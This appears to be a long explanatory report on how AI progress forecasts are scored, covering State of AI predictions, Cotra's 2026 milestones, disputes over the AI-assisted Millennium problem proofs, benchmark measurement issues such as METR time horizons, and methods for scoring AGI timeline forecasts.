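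### Hits, partials and misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has the longest public record of short-range AI forecasts. It ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grades them a year later without ever changing the wording. By its own count, the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The hit rate is 48% with no credit for partial hits and 67% with full credit. The authors give half credit and get 57%. For the latest batch of ten, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, the range is 20% to 70%. Grading full hits also takes judgment. The authors predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. The report's scorecard counts this as a hit because a model called Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, though not overall.

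The predictions come without probabilities, so it's impossible to tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. The forecasters argue, reasonably, that they mostly predict unusual events, and that someone who always bet on nothing unusual happening would score well but say nothing useful. If they had given each prediction a 30% chance, a 48% hit rate would show that they were too cautious, and if they had given each an 80% chance, it would show that they were overconfident. Through the 2024 report, they did better on companies' products and behavior (75% with half credit) than on investment and geopolitics (38% each). Many of the predictions that missed came true later. For example, in 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and this happened after the deadline.

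Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder tasks that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed these forecasts in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task given 80% | By August | Task given 20% | By August |
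|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game or a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
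| Math | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If "probably" and "arguably" count as done, AI had managed three of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks. These results match those of the ten days of rain forecasts, so the Brier score is also 0.22. If AI also manages either the party or the short film by December, and nothing else, the score will fall to 0.16, which a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities.

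Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She based this on her sense of how early the completed tasks came, which is strongest in math. The tally doesn't show it, because she had forecast only where things would stand at the end of the year. She also relied a good deal on two AI models for grading, whose grades sometimes differed. One model's first answer was that the four-minute film already existed, but when Cotra asked for examples, it found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

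For 2025, one of the best forecasters in the survey overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She predicted $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. The median participant made almost the same revenue error.

### Who expected too much?

Like Cotra's benchmark forecasts, *AI 2027* and the AI Digest volunteers predicted faster progress than occurred. Both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and events overall moved at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. The volunteers also expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did. Some of them thought large effects on jobs would lead more people to name the issue as a concern in polls.

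Prominent people have made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, records that four of its five settled forecasts missed. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth forecast, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, came true. The site selects the highest-profile predictions, so these five results are weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

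Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He found that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. He and the Ledger could both be right about the same forecast, since one that comes true a year late has missed its date but is only modestly wrong about the timing. Someone deciding what to prepare for would rather have a forecast that predicts an event a year too early than one that predicts it 20 years too late, but someone deciding whether to hire radiologists this year needs the date to be right.

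### A flawed method or one long surprise?

The largest underestimates were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The usual examples are the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. As late as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting. That September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it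 a milestone in the history of mathematics and noted that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together.

Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute why forecasters keep underestimating AI, and the researchers disagreed. Some see no special problem, because unlikely events sometimes happen and progress in math, coding and revenue all depends on how fast AI improves in general. If AI improved faster than expected between 2022 and 2026, dozens of forecasts would have failed for that one reason.

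The superforecasters' probabilities in the tournament imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four AI outcomes happening if they were independent. But if one hidden cause produced all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43, which was the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. A miss at those odds could plausibly be bad luck, and a forecaster who has one need not change her methods.

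The other camp thinks the superforecasters' method fails for AI. Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it a little for the particular case. This works well for elections and wars, where people who reason from one big theory usually do worse, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did. In AI, though, people have done well by relying on one big theory, that systems improve predictably as developers give them more computing power and data. A base rate for solved Millennium problems comes from decades in which only humans were working on them, so it was bound to mislead once machines could do the work.

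Several of the results fit this explanation. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament beat the superforecasters on every AI benchmark, and the AI Digest volunteers, who mostly expected fast progress, were close on several. AI forecasting systems that now match the best humans on ordinary questions have made the same mistake about AI. Forecasters also continued to underestimate progress after the first underestimates were public. If they had merely been unlucky before 2025, they should have reset their starting points and then erred in both directions, but the panel's forecasts in late 2025 and early 2026 were mostly too low again.

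Todd's account of his forecasting errors suggests that they were correctable. In early 2025 he could see that progress had been faster since 2024 but didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that benchmark scores rose by a steady number of points. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as a later one from 10% to 20%, so forecasts that assume steady point gains will be far too low. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

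Superforecasters seem to have adjusted as well. In 2022 they were more skeptical than the experts. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. If superforecasters had a lasting bias against AI progress, it is now smaller than the experts'.

Judging forecasters only by the events that surprised them makes them look worse than they are, as it does with financial crashes. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now.

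The two explanations imply different errors in future forecasts. If the underestimates came from one prolonged surprise, some forecasts should start to come out too high and others too low as progress slows down or forecasters catch up. If base rates are the wrong tool, people who use them will keep forecasting too low for as long as the trend lasts. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, but the panel's monthly forecasts should show sooner which explanation is right.

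On the evidence so far, the error more likely came from choosing the wrong base rate than from using base rates at all. How often a machine had done something before was a poor starting point in 2022, and how fast scores had been rising would have been a better one. That isn't a reason to raise every forecast of AI progress. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that when they asked an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, it gave higher figures for every AI question without working out what would follow from that assumption. Doing the same would have made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern even worse.

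## Why do people dispute whether an AI forecast came true?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical arguments, certified the proof as correct the next day. Few AI milestones have had such a clear outcome, yet some people who had forecast that AI would solve a problem of this kind can't say whether they were right, because forecasters had answered differently worded questions.

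### One proof, several questions

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. The table compares four questions that the proof might have settled.

| Question | What AI must do | What settles it | Does the Riemann proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet between Matt Schwartz and Daniel Litt | Nothing in particular | A proof of the hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Yes |
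| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Solve a problem or "substantially assist" | Reports by the Clay institute, then a vote of five mathematicians | Not yet |
| Metaculus | Solve a problem while "operating independently" | Publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal | No |
| Mantic | Produce the whole argument itself, though people may prompt it | A peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission" | Not so far |

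The bet was the easiest to settle. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, Schwartz made it with Litt, a mathematician, in December 2024 at even odds, and won $200. But even the date of the proof has two possible answers. A joke diary from the future, posted in July 2026, said the hypothesis was proved on November 21, which was exactly right if the certification counts and a day late if the release does.

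The expert panel's question is harder to settle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* sets deadlines at the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The answer is "Yes" if there are "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found" by AI or by people who say AI helped substantially. Five specialists then vote on whether AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports, the answer is "No".

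The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow it to consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute has "sole discretion" to decide whether they have. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of publishing a traditional paper. Even if a journal had published the proof the day he released the code, the institute could not have considered it for the prize before November 2028.

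If "credible reports" means a decision on the prize, the answer for 2027 must therefore be "No". But the wording requires only a report that a solution has been found, which the institute could issue at any time. Its president, Martin Bridson, has called the proof "an announcement of historic significance". On the prize, he said "We haven't decided" and that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* He doesn't quite say in either remark that the problem is solved.

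One forecaster's score depends almost entirely on whether the organizers accept a statement from the Clay institute as a credible report. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because the Clay rules require a two-year wait. His Brier penalty will be 0.96 if the organizers accept such a statement and 0.0004 if the answer is "No".

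The five mathematicians would probably agree that AI gave substantial help. Alpöge says he led Claude to a promising approach, after which it "far outpaced me near the finish line". However, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI. He says it still has problems, but if he fixes them, someone could argue that the hypothesis would have been settled without AI. That argument should fail because the criterion concerns AI's part in this particular solution, but the word "likely" leaves room for it.

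The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets two further conditions, and the proof as released meets neither. A journal could still publish the proof, but the AI did not operate independently, because a mathematician guided the work. The median forecast before the proof was 2035, which could still turn out to be about right even though AI has already done most of the work on such a problem.

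Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lists two ways of settling the question, but one is impossible because it requires a submission approved by the Clay institute, which doesn't take direct submissions.

The Riemann proof may not even be relevant to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which stood at 38% in November 2025. OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the problems, Navier–Stokes, two months earlier. Navier–Stokes came "next" if the announcement date decides the order, but the Clay institute could accept the Riemann proof first. It's also unclear whether the Navier–Stokes solution counts as "by AI", because mathematicians worked on it too, as the European Mathematical Society noted.

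These questions combine three uncertainties: what AI can do, how much people will help it, and how fast an institution will confirm the result. Suppose one forecaster was 90% sure that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030 but gave the Clay institute only a 30% chance of confirming it in time. Another gave AI a 27% chance and was certain the institute would confirm a solution in time. Both would answer 27%. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave medians of about 20% for 2030, and Mayland suspects that the institute's detailed rules lowered some of these forecasts. He counts seven years between the publication of the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and the institute's announcement. A similar delay after the Riemann proof would mean confirmation in about 2033. We therefore can't treat 20% as the panel's view of AI's mathematical ability.

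### When the measure changes or disappears

At the end of 2024, AI Digest's forecasting survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for its models' powers of persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it used for these ratings, and the survey's organizers declared the question void, as Epoch AI reports.

This was a reasonable decision, but it affected the result. On the three ratings that OpenAI kept, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The organizers could also have argued that the rating never rose, so the answer was "No". The same forecasts would then have averaged 0.233, slightly better than always saying 50%.

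A company that publishes the only measure of something can stop publishing it at any time, for reasons unrelated to forecasters, which leaves questions that depend on it impossible to score. If companies tend to stop publishing figures that are about to look bad, the questions that can still be scored will also give a misleading picture.

Corrections can matter as much as cancellations. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so its error was 6.3 points if graded before the correction and 12.6 points if graded after.

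Sometimes the starting value changes. The expert panel forecast that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The experts had been told that the figure was about 2%, but a later version of the same study put it at about 4.1%. An expert who meant "nine times as much as now" and one who simply thought 18% was plausible gave the same answer, but only the first would want to revise it.

A forecast may also exceed the highest score a benchmark allows. Epoch AI cites estimates that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, are faulty, which could make a forecast of 97% impossible to reach however good AI became at programming. Epoch AI doubts that these faults explain the actual result of 81%, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, some respondents forecast scores above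 the estimated maximum of 1.82.

Benchmark forecasts are also scored against the best result anyone has measured, which may be lower than the best that existing models could achieve. The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks two rival models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so the forecast of 1.1 may have been too low even though it was close to the measured score.

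Some measures were never fully public. The panel also forecast what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, as measured by a repeat of a 2024 study. That study counted papers whose abstracts contained certain keywords, but the list of keywords isn't public, so only the study's authors can repeat it exactly.

### Possible, but not shown

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 gave an 80% chance that AI could organize a birthday party for about 20 children, including sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake within a budget. In her August review in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that every component seemed to exist but that she hadn't seen anyone put them together. She also asked AI models to grade the forecast. One answer was that the task had probably been done without anyone documenting it, and another was that it hadn't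 been done yet. She added that the task might be possible only with more setup and expense than anyone wants for a child's party.

The difficulty comes from forecasting an ability instead of an event. A successful party would prove that AI can organize one, but the lack of a known example proves very little, especially if few people have tried. Cotra was more confident that AI couldn't yet plan a wedding for 100 guests, because companies would have a strong incentive to offer this and she thought she would have heard about the first one.

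People can also dispute a forecast when its wording differs from what the forecaster meant. Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a mathematics paper that a top journal could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. Cotra decided that AI had met the forecast "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. This is a fair account of what she meant, but a critic could fairly object that her forecast said "write" and that she is scoring a different one.

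A result can also satisfy a forecast's wording but perhaps not its purpose. After OpenAI's announcement, Scientific American described the Clay institute's Navier–Stokes problem as solved "as written", but immediately qualified this. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI. The earlier result would fulfil a forecast based on the official problem description, but might not fulfil one about whether mathematicians consider the matter closed.

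Forecasts that compare AI with people can be just as hard to judge. Cotra had predicted that AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. One version of Claude finished a Pokémon game in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and another finished a different Pokémon game in June in about 50 hours. Cotra counted the forecast as met partly because she thinks the fairest way to compare them is by computation, and she estimates that a child's brain uses far more than Claude does. Someone who compared elapsed time instead would have rejected the first run and perhaps accepted the second.

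Asking forecasters to predict a panel's verdict can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked forecasters what percentage of its panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario fits best. The scenarios cover areas as different as novels and household robots, so a panelist may have to choose between them when AI has advanced rapidly in mathematics but not in dishwashing.

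The institute reported the average answer for "rapid" as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. But an expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and the rest will reject it would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will choose it. Because the same answer can reflect either belief, the average can't be read as the probability of rapid progress.

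### Dated claims by company heads

Disputes about executives' forecasts usually start with the wording. According to Mayland, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Press coverage later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes.

A year and a half from then was mid-2026, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution that September. As a forecast about AI in general, Hassabis's remark was only a few months early and the press had guessed the right problem, but as a forecast about his own company, it got the winner wrong. He could also deny having made a forecast at all, since he apparently said only that they "might" be that close. Mayland still found the remark useful, and it was the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

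Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, but the verdict depends on whose code he meant. If AI writes 90% of the code at companies that produce a tenth of the world's software, and 30% everywhere else, its worldwide share is only 36%. The figure also depends on whether to count lines that AI drafts and a programmer rewrites, and code that nobody keeps. A company can answer these questions from its own records, but no agency publishes a worldwide count.

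OpenAI's goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 is even harder to score, because a target isn't a forecast. A company may set a date it thinks it has only a 30% chance of meeting, to make its staff work faster. Missing that date wouldn't show that the company had judged the future poorly. "Intern" also needs a definition, since the work of human interns ranges from tidying data to writing publishable papers. A reader who wants a forecast would need to ask the company for the probability that it will meet its target, and for a test that an outsider could run.

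### How good are the measurements?

Better wording can't help if the underlying measurements aren't comparable. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the evidence instead. He collected records for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, hoping to relate the computing power used to train each system to its METR time horizon, here the length of task it can complete half the time.

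Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a time horizon. Any forecast of the time horizon that a given increase in computing power will produce would rest on those seven systems, which Costa notes were not chosen to be representative.

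METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit, so an error in its method could affect most of the audit's evidence. That share partly reflects Costa's choice of systems, many of which he selected for the analysis he had originally planned. It doesn't measure METR's share of all evidence about AI.

The audit found that a new version of a test can change how much progress the test shows. Seven systems had time horizons on both METR's original set of tasks and its revised one, and the revision increased longer horizons by more than shorter ones. Costa estimates that a tenfold rise on the old version corresponds to a sixteenfold rise on the new one, though with only seven systems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 25. Someone who correctly predicted a tenfold rise on the old version could therefore seem much too cautious if the judge used the new one.

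Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. To find a task's length, METR typically has about four software engineers attempt it, then averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks this didn't produce a usable figure, and METR relied on an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

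> log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

Here p is the AI's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%. At that length the left side is zero, so log₂(time horizon) = ability / slope. The formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead and found that this assumption fails for short tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For some systems with time horizons of a few minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Their curves also predicted success on unseen tasks better than a straight-line version of METR's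 method on all 12 measures they tried, though some differences were small.

They also found that running the same AI on the same task ten times gives much less information than ten independent tests would. If an AI's attempts at a task were independent, as in the simpler model, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

This doesn't overturn the main finding that time horizons have grown exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. METR's assumption is close to correct outside the range from two to 30 minutes, so forecasts about recent systems, whose time horizons are measured in hours, are mostly unaffected. A bigger risk for those forecasts is that METR runs out of long enough tasks. Its longest ones take people about 30 hours, and longer ones may not follow the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart ended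 with Claude Mythos in May 2026. If METR published nothing further, the expert panel's forecasts of the METR record at the end of 2026 would need another way to be scored.

### Rules that would have prevented the disputes

Most of these disputes arose because the wording left a choice to whoever would judge whether the forecast came true. The forecaster can make each of these choices in advance.

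| Dispute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Is a computer-checked proof enough without the Clay institute? | Forecast the discovery and its official recognition separately |
| Did AI do it "independently"? | List what people may do, such as choose the problem, suggest an approach or edit the result |
| OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating | Say whether a missing measure voids the question, counts as "No" or leads to a named fallback |
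| The OSWorld score changed | Set a date for reading the figure and ignore later corrections |
| METR revised its set of tasks | Name the version, and say how to convert scores if another replaces it |
| The best model may not have been tested | Forecast the highest published score, and call it that |
| Nobody has tried the birthday party | Forecast a public demonstration, or arrange a test before the deadline |
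| AI found the mathematics but couldn't write the paper | Ask about each step separately |
| "90% of code" | Name the company, the period, the unit and who will count |

The Millennium question could then become three:

> By December 31, 2030, will the organizations behind Lean certify a complete solution to any of the six Millennium problems that were open in July 2025? If so, will at least three of five mathematicians, appointed before the question opens, agree that an AI system supplied an essential idea that no person had given it? Will the Clay Mathematics Institute award a prize for any such solution by the same date?

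The Riemann proof would have settled the first question within a day. The second would still need human judgment, but no one could choose the judges to suit the answer. The third would remain open, and people would no longer read a low forecast on it as doubt about AI.

Costa asks forecasters to specify more details, including the exact model, the tools it may use and how much computation it may use on each task. This is sensible for a benchmark forecast, because any of these can change the score even if the underlying model stays the same. In a public forecast, it could produce a page of conditions that few people would read. The author can put a plain sentence first and the full criteria below it, as long as the two agree. Mayland admits that this kind of checking can be "annoying and nitpicky", but warns that without it 100 people may forecast 100 different questions.

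## Can a forecast of when AGI arrives be scored before it arrives?

Even a clearly worded timeline forecast may take decades to resolve. But a complete forecast gives probabilities for many dates. For example, it might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with the remaining 20% for later or never. Each year without AGI therefore counts slightly against the forecasters who gave it a higher chance of arriving by then.

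Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of a certain year and another gave it 1%. If nothing happens, the skeptic had given that outcome a 99% chance and her rival had given it 90%:

> likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

If a skeptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by a certain date, a bolder forecaster gives it 10%, and the date passes without AGI, an observer who had trusted both equally should favor the skeptic by only 52% to 48%. The skeptic gave that outcome just 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times the probability the bolder forecaster did. If the bolder forecaster had said 40%, the ratio would be 0.99/0.60 = 1.65, and the observer should favor the skeptic by 62% to 38%. If AGI arrives by the date, the ratio is 10 to 1 in the bolder forecaster's favor, or 40 to 1 if the forecast was 40%. The difference between the two forecasters' logarithmic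 scores is the logarithm of this ratio.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom doesn't affirm it by then, superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.09 times the probability that experts did (99% against 91%), after an eight-year wait.

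Waiting longer makes it easier to score these forecasts before AGI arrives, but only slowly. The table compares a forecaster whose median date for AGI is five years away with one whose median is 20 years away. Each thinks the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until it arrives.

| Years without AGI | Chance of this, by the five-year forecast | Chance of this, by the 20-year forecast | Likelihood ratio |
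|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 97% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25% | 71% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 6% | 50% | 8 |

It would take about 29 years to reach a ratio of 20 to 1. Until AGI arrives, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability always has the best score, even if that probability was zero. The score is still proper, because skeptics risk a large penalty if AGI comes. But scores published before then can show only how much forecasters who gave higher probabilities have lost so far, and can't show that anyone was too skeptical.

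### Why a median isn't enough

Many forecasters publish only a median, the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Two people can share a median and disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive by most other dates. Suppose both say ten years. One thinks the chance is the same every year, which gives AGI a 29% chance of arriving within five years. The other expects almost nothing before the eighth year and gives the first five years 1%. If five years pass without AGI, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.71 = 1.4 in favor of the second forecaster, but nobody could calculate that from the medians alone. Even if the median date passes without AGI, a forecaster can fairly say that she gave that outcome a 50% chance.

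The most likely single year, or mode, is even less informative. A forecaster who thinks the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year will always name the coming year as the most likely, even if her median is 20 years away. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers confused modes with medians. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Lifland's was 2031. The Guardian and others later compared the pair's old modal year with new figures based on medians, which made the change in their forecasts look larger than it was.

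Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 is close to its deadline, but it will be hard to score because the company's probability is unclear. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, and noted that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50%. If Anthropic meant 60% and the prediction fails, a skeptic who said 5% will have given that outcome 2.4 times the probability Anthropic did. If Anthropic meant 20%, the skeptic will have given it only 1.2 times the probability. Redwood Research also noted that the prediction could be scored late if a company keeps its most powerful systems to itself.

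In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend first asking forecasters whether the event will ever happen, then asking for the dates by which it becomes 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened. Those answers show enough of how the probability rises over time for the organizer to score the forecast each year.

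### Do nearer milestones help?

One could judge forecasts of AGI before it arrives by scoring the forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, then trusting the most accurate ones about AGI. The 2022 tournament partly tested this idea. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far with their estimates of various long-run risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

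This was a weak test of whether short-run accuracy can identify good AGI forecasters. Many of the short-run questions concerned other subjects, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and the groups differed little in accuracy. The long-run questions were about risk, not dates, and someone can expect AGI soon but think it fairly safe. Still, the tournament provides no evidence that a good short-run record makes a person's AGI date more credible. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either the specialists or the superforecasters on the long-run questions, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments.

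A milestone is useful for testing timelines only if people with different timelines give it different probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that in AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it also notes that two people can expect identical scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it. No benchmark result can settle that disagreement, which Epoch AI identifies as a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of Mechanize, an AI company.

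A forecaster can say in advance how much a milestone would change her forecast of when AGI arrives. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of completing month-long software projects by 2028 if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 60% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her 40% to 47% if AI reaches the milestone and lower it to 25% if it doesn't. Reaching it would raise her forecast only a little because she thought it was likely in either case.

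Some forecasters build their dates from a trend that others can check along the way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

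> months to go = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. It also implies an uplift of about 6.3 by August 2027, which people could compare with the real figure. But people disagree about the current figure. A METR study put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks that is too low. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. A missed milestone might therefore reflect a bad measurement. An Automated Coder would also not yet be AGI.

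### Revisions that all go one way

The forecaster waiting for the software milestone expects to move to 47% if AI reaches it and to 25% if it doesn't. She gives AI a 68% chance of reaching it, and 68% of 47 plus 32% of 25 is 40, her present forecast. On average, then, she doesn't expect her probability to rise or fall. The same is true of any consistent forecaster, because if she expects to say 50% next year, she already has reason to say 50% today. A long series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that she keeps neglecting something she could have taken into account.

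This test applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, not to the median date, which tends to move later until AGI arrives. Someone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year and puts her median 20 years away will still put it 20 years away next year, a year later than before. Her probability for the original date falls only from 50% to 48%, and this is balanced by the small chance that AGI would have arrived during the year and raised it to 100%. A median that steadily moves earlier therefore needs more explanation than one that steadily moves later, which can happen without any forecasting error.

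Lifland and colleagues published their past median forecasts for AGI, so an approximate check is possible. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Not recorded |
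| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland revised his date five times, always to an earlier one, for a total of 29 years. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, the chance of all five being earlier would be 1 in 32. Some of the revisions were clearly caused by new evidence. In 2022, for example, he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. But he thinks he moved to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. That reason is more suspicious, because he could have asked such people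 for their views earlier.

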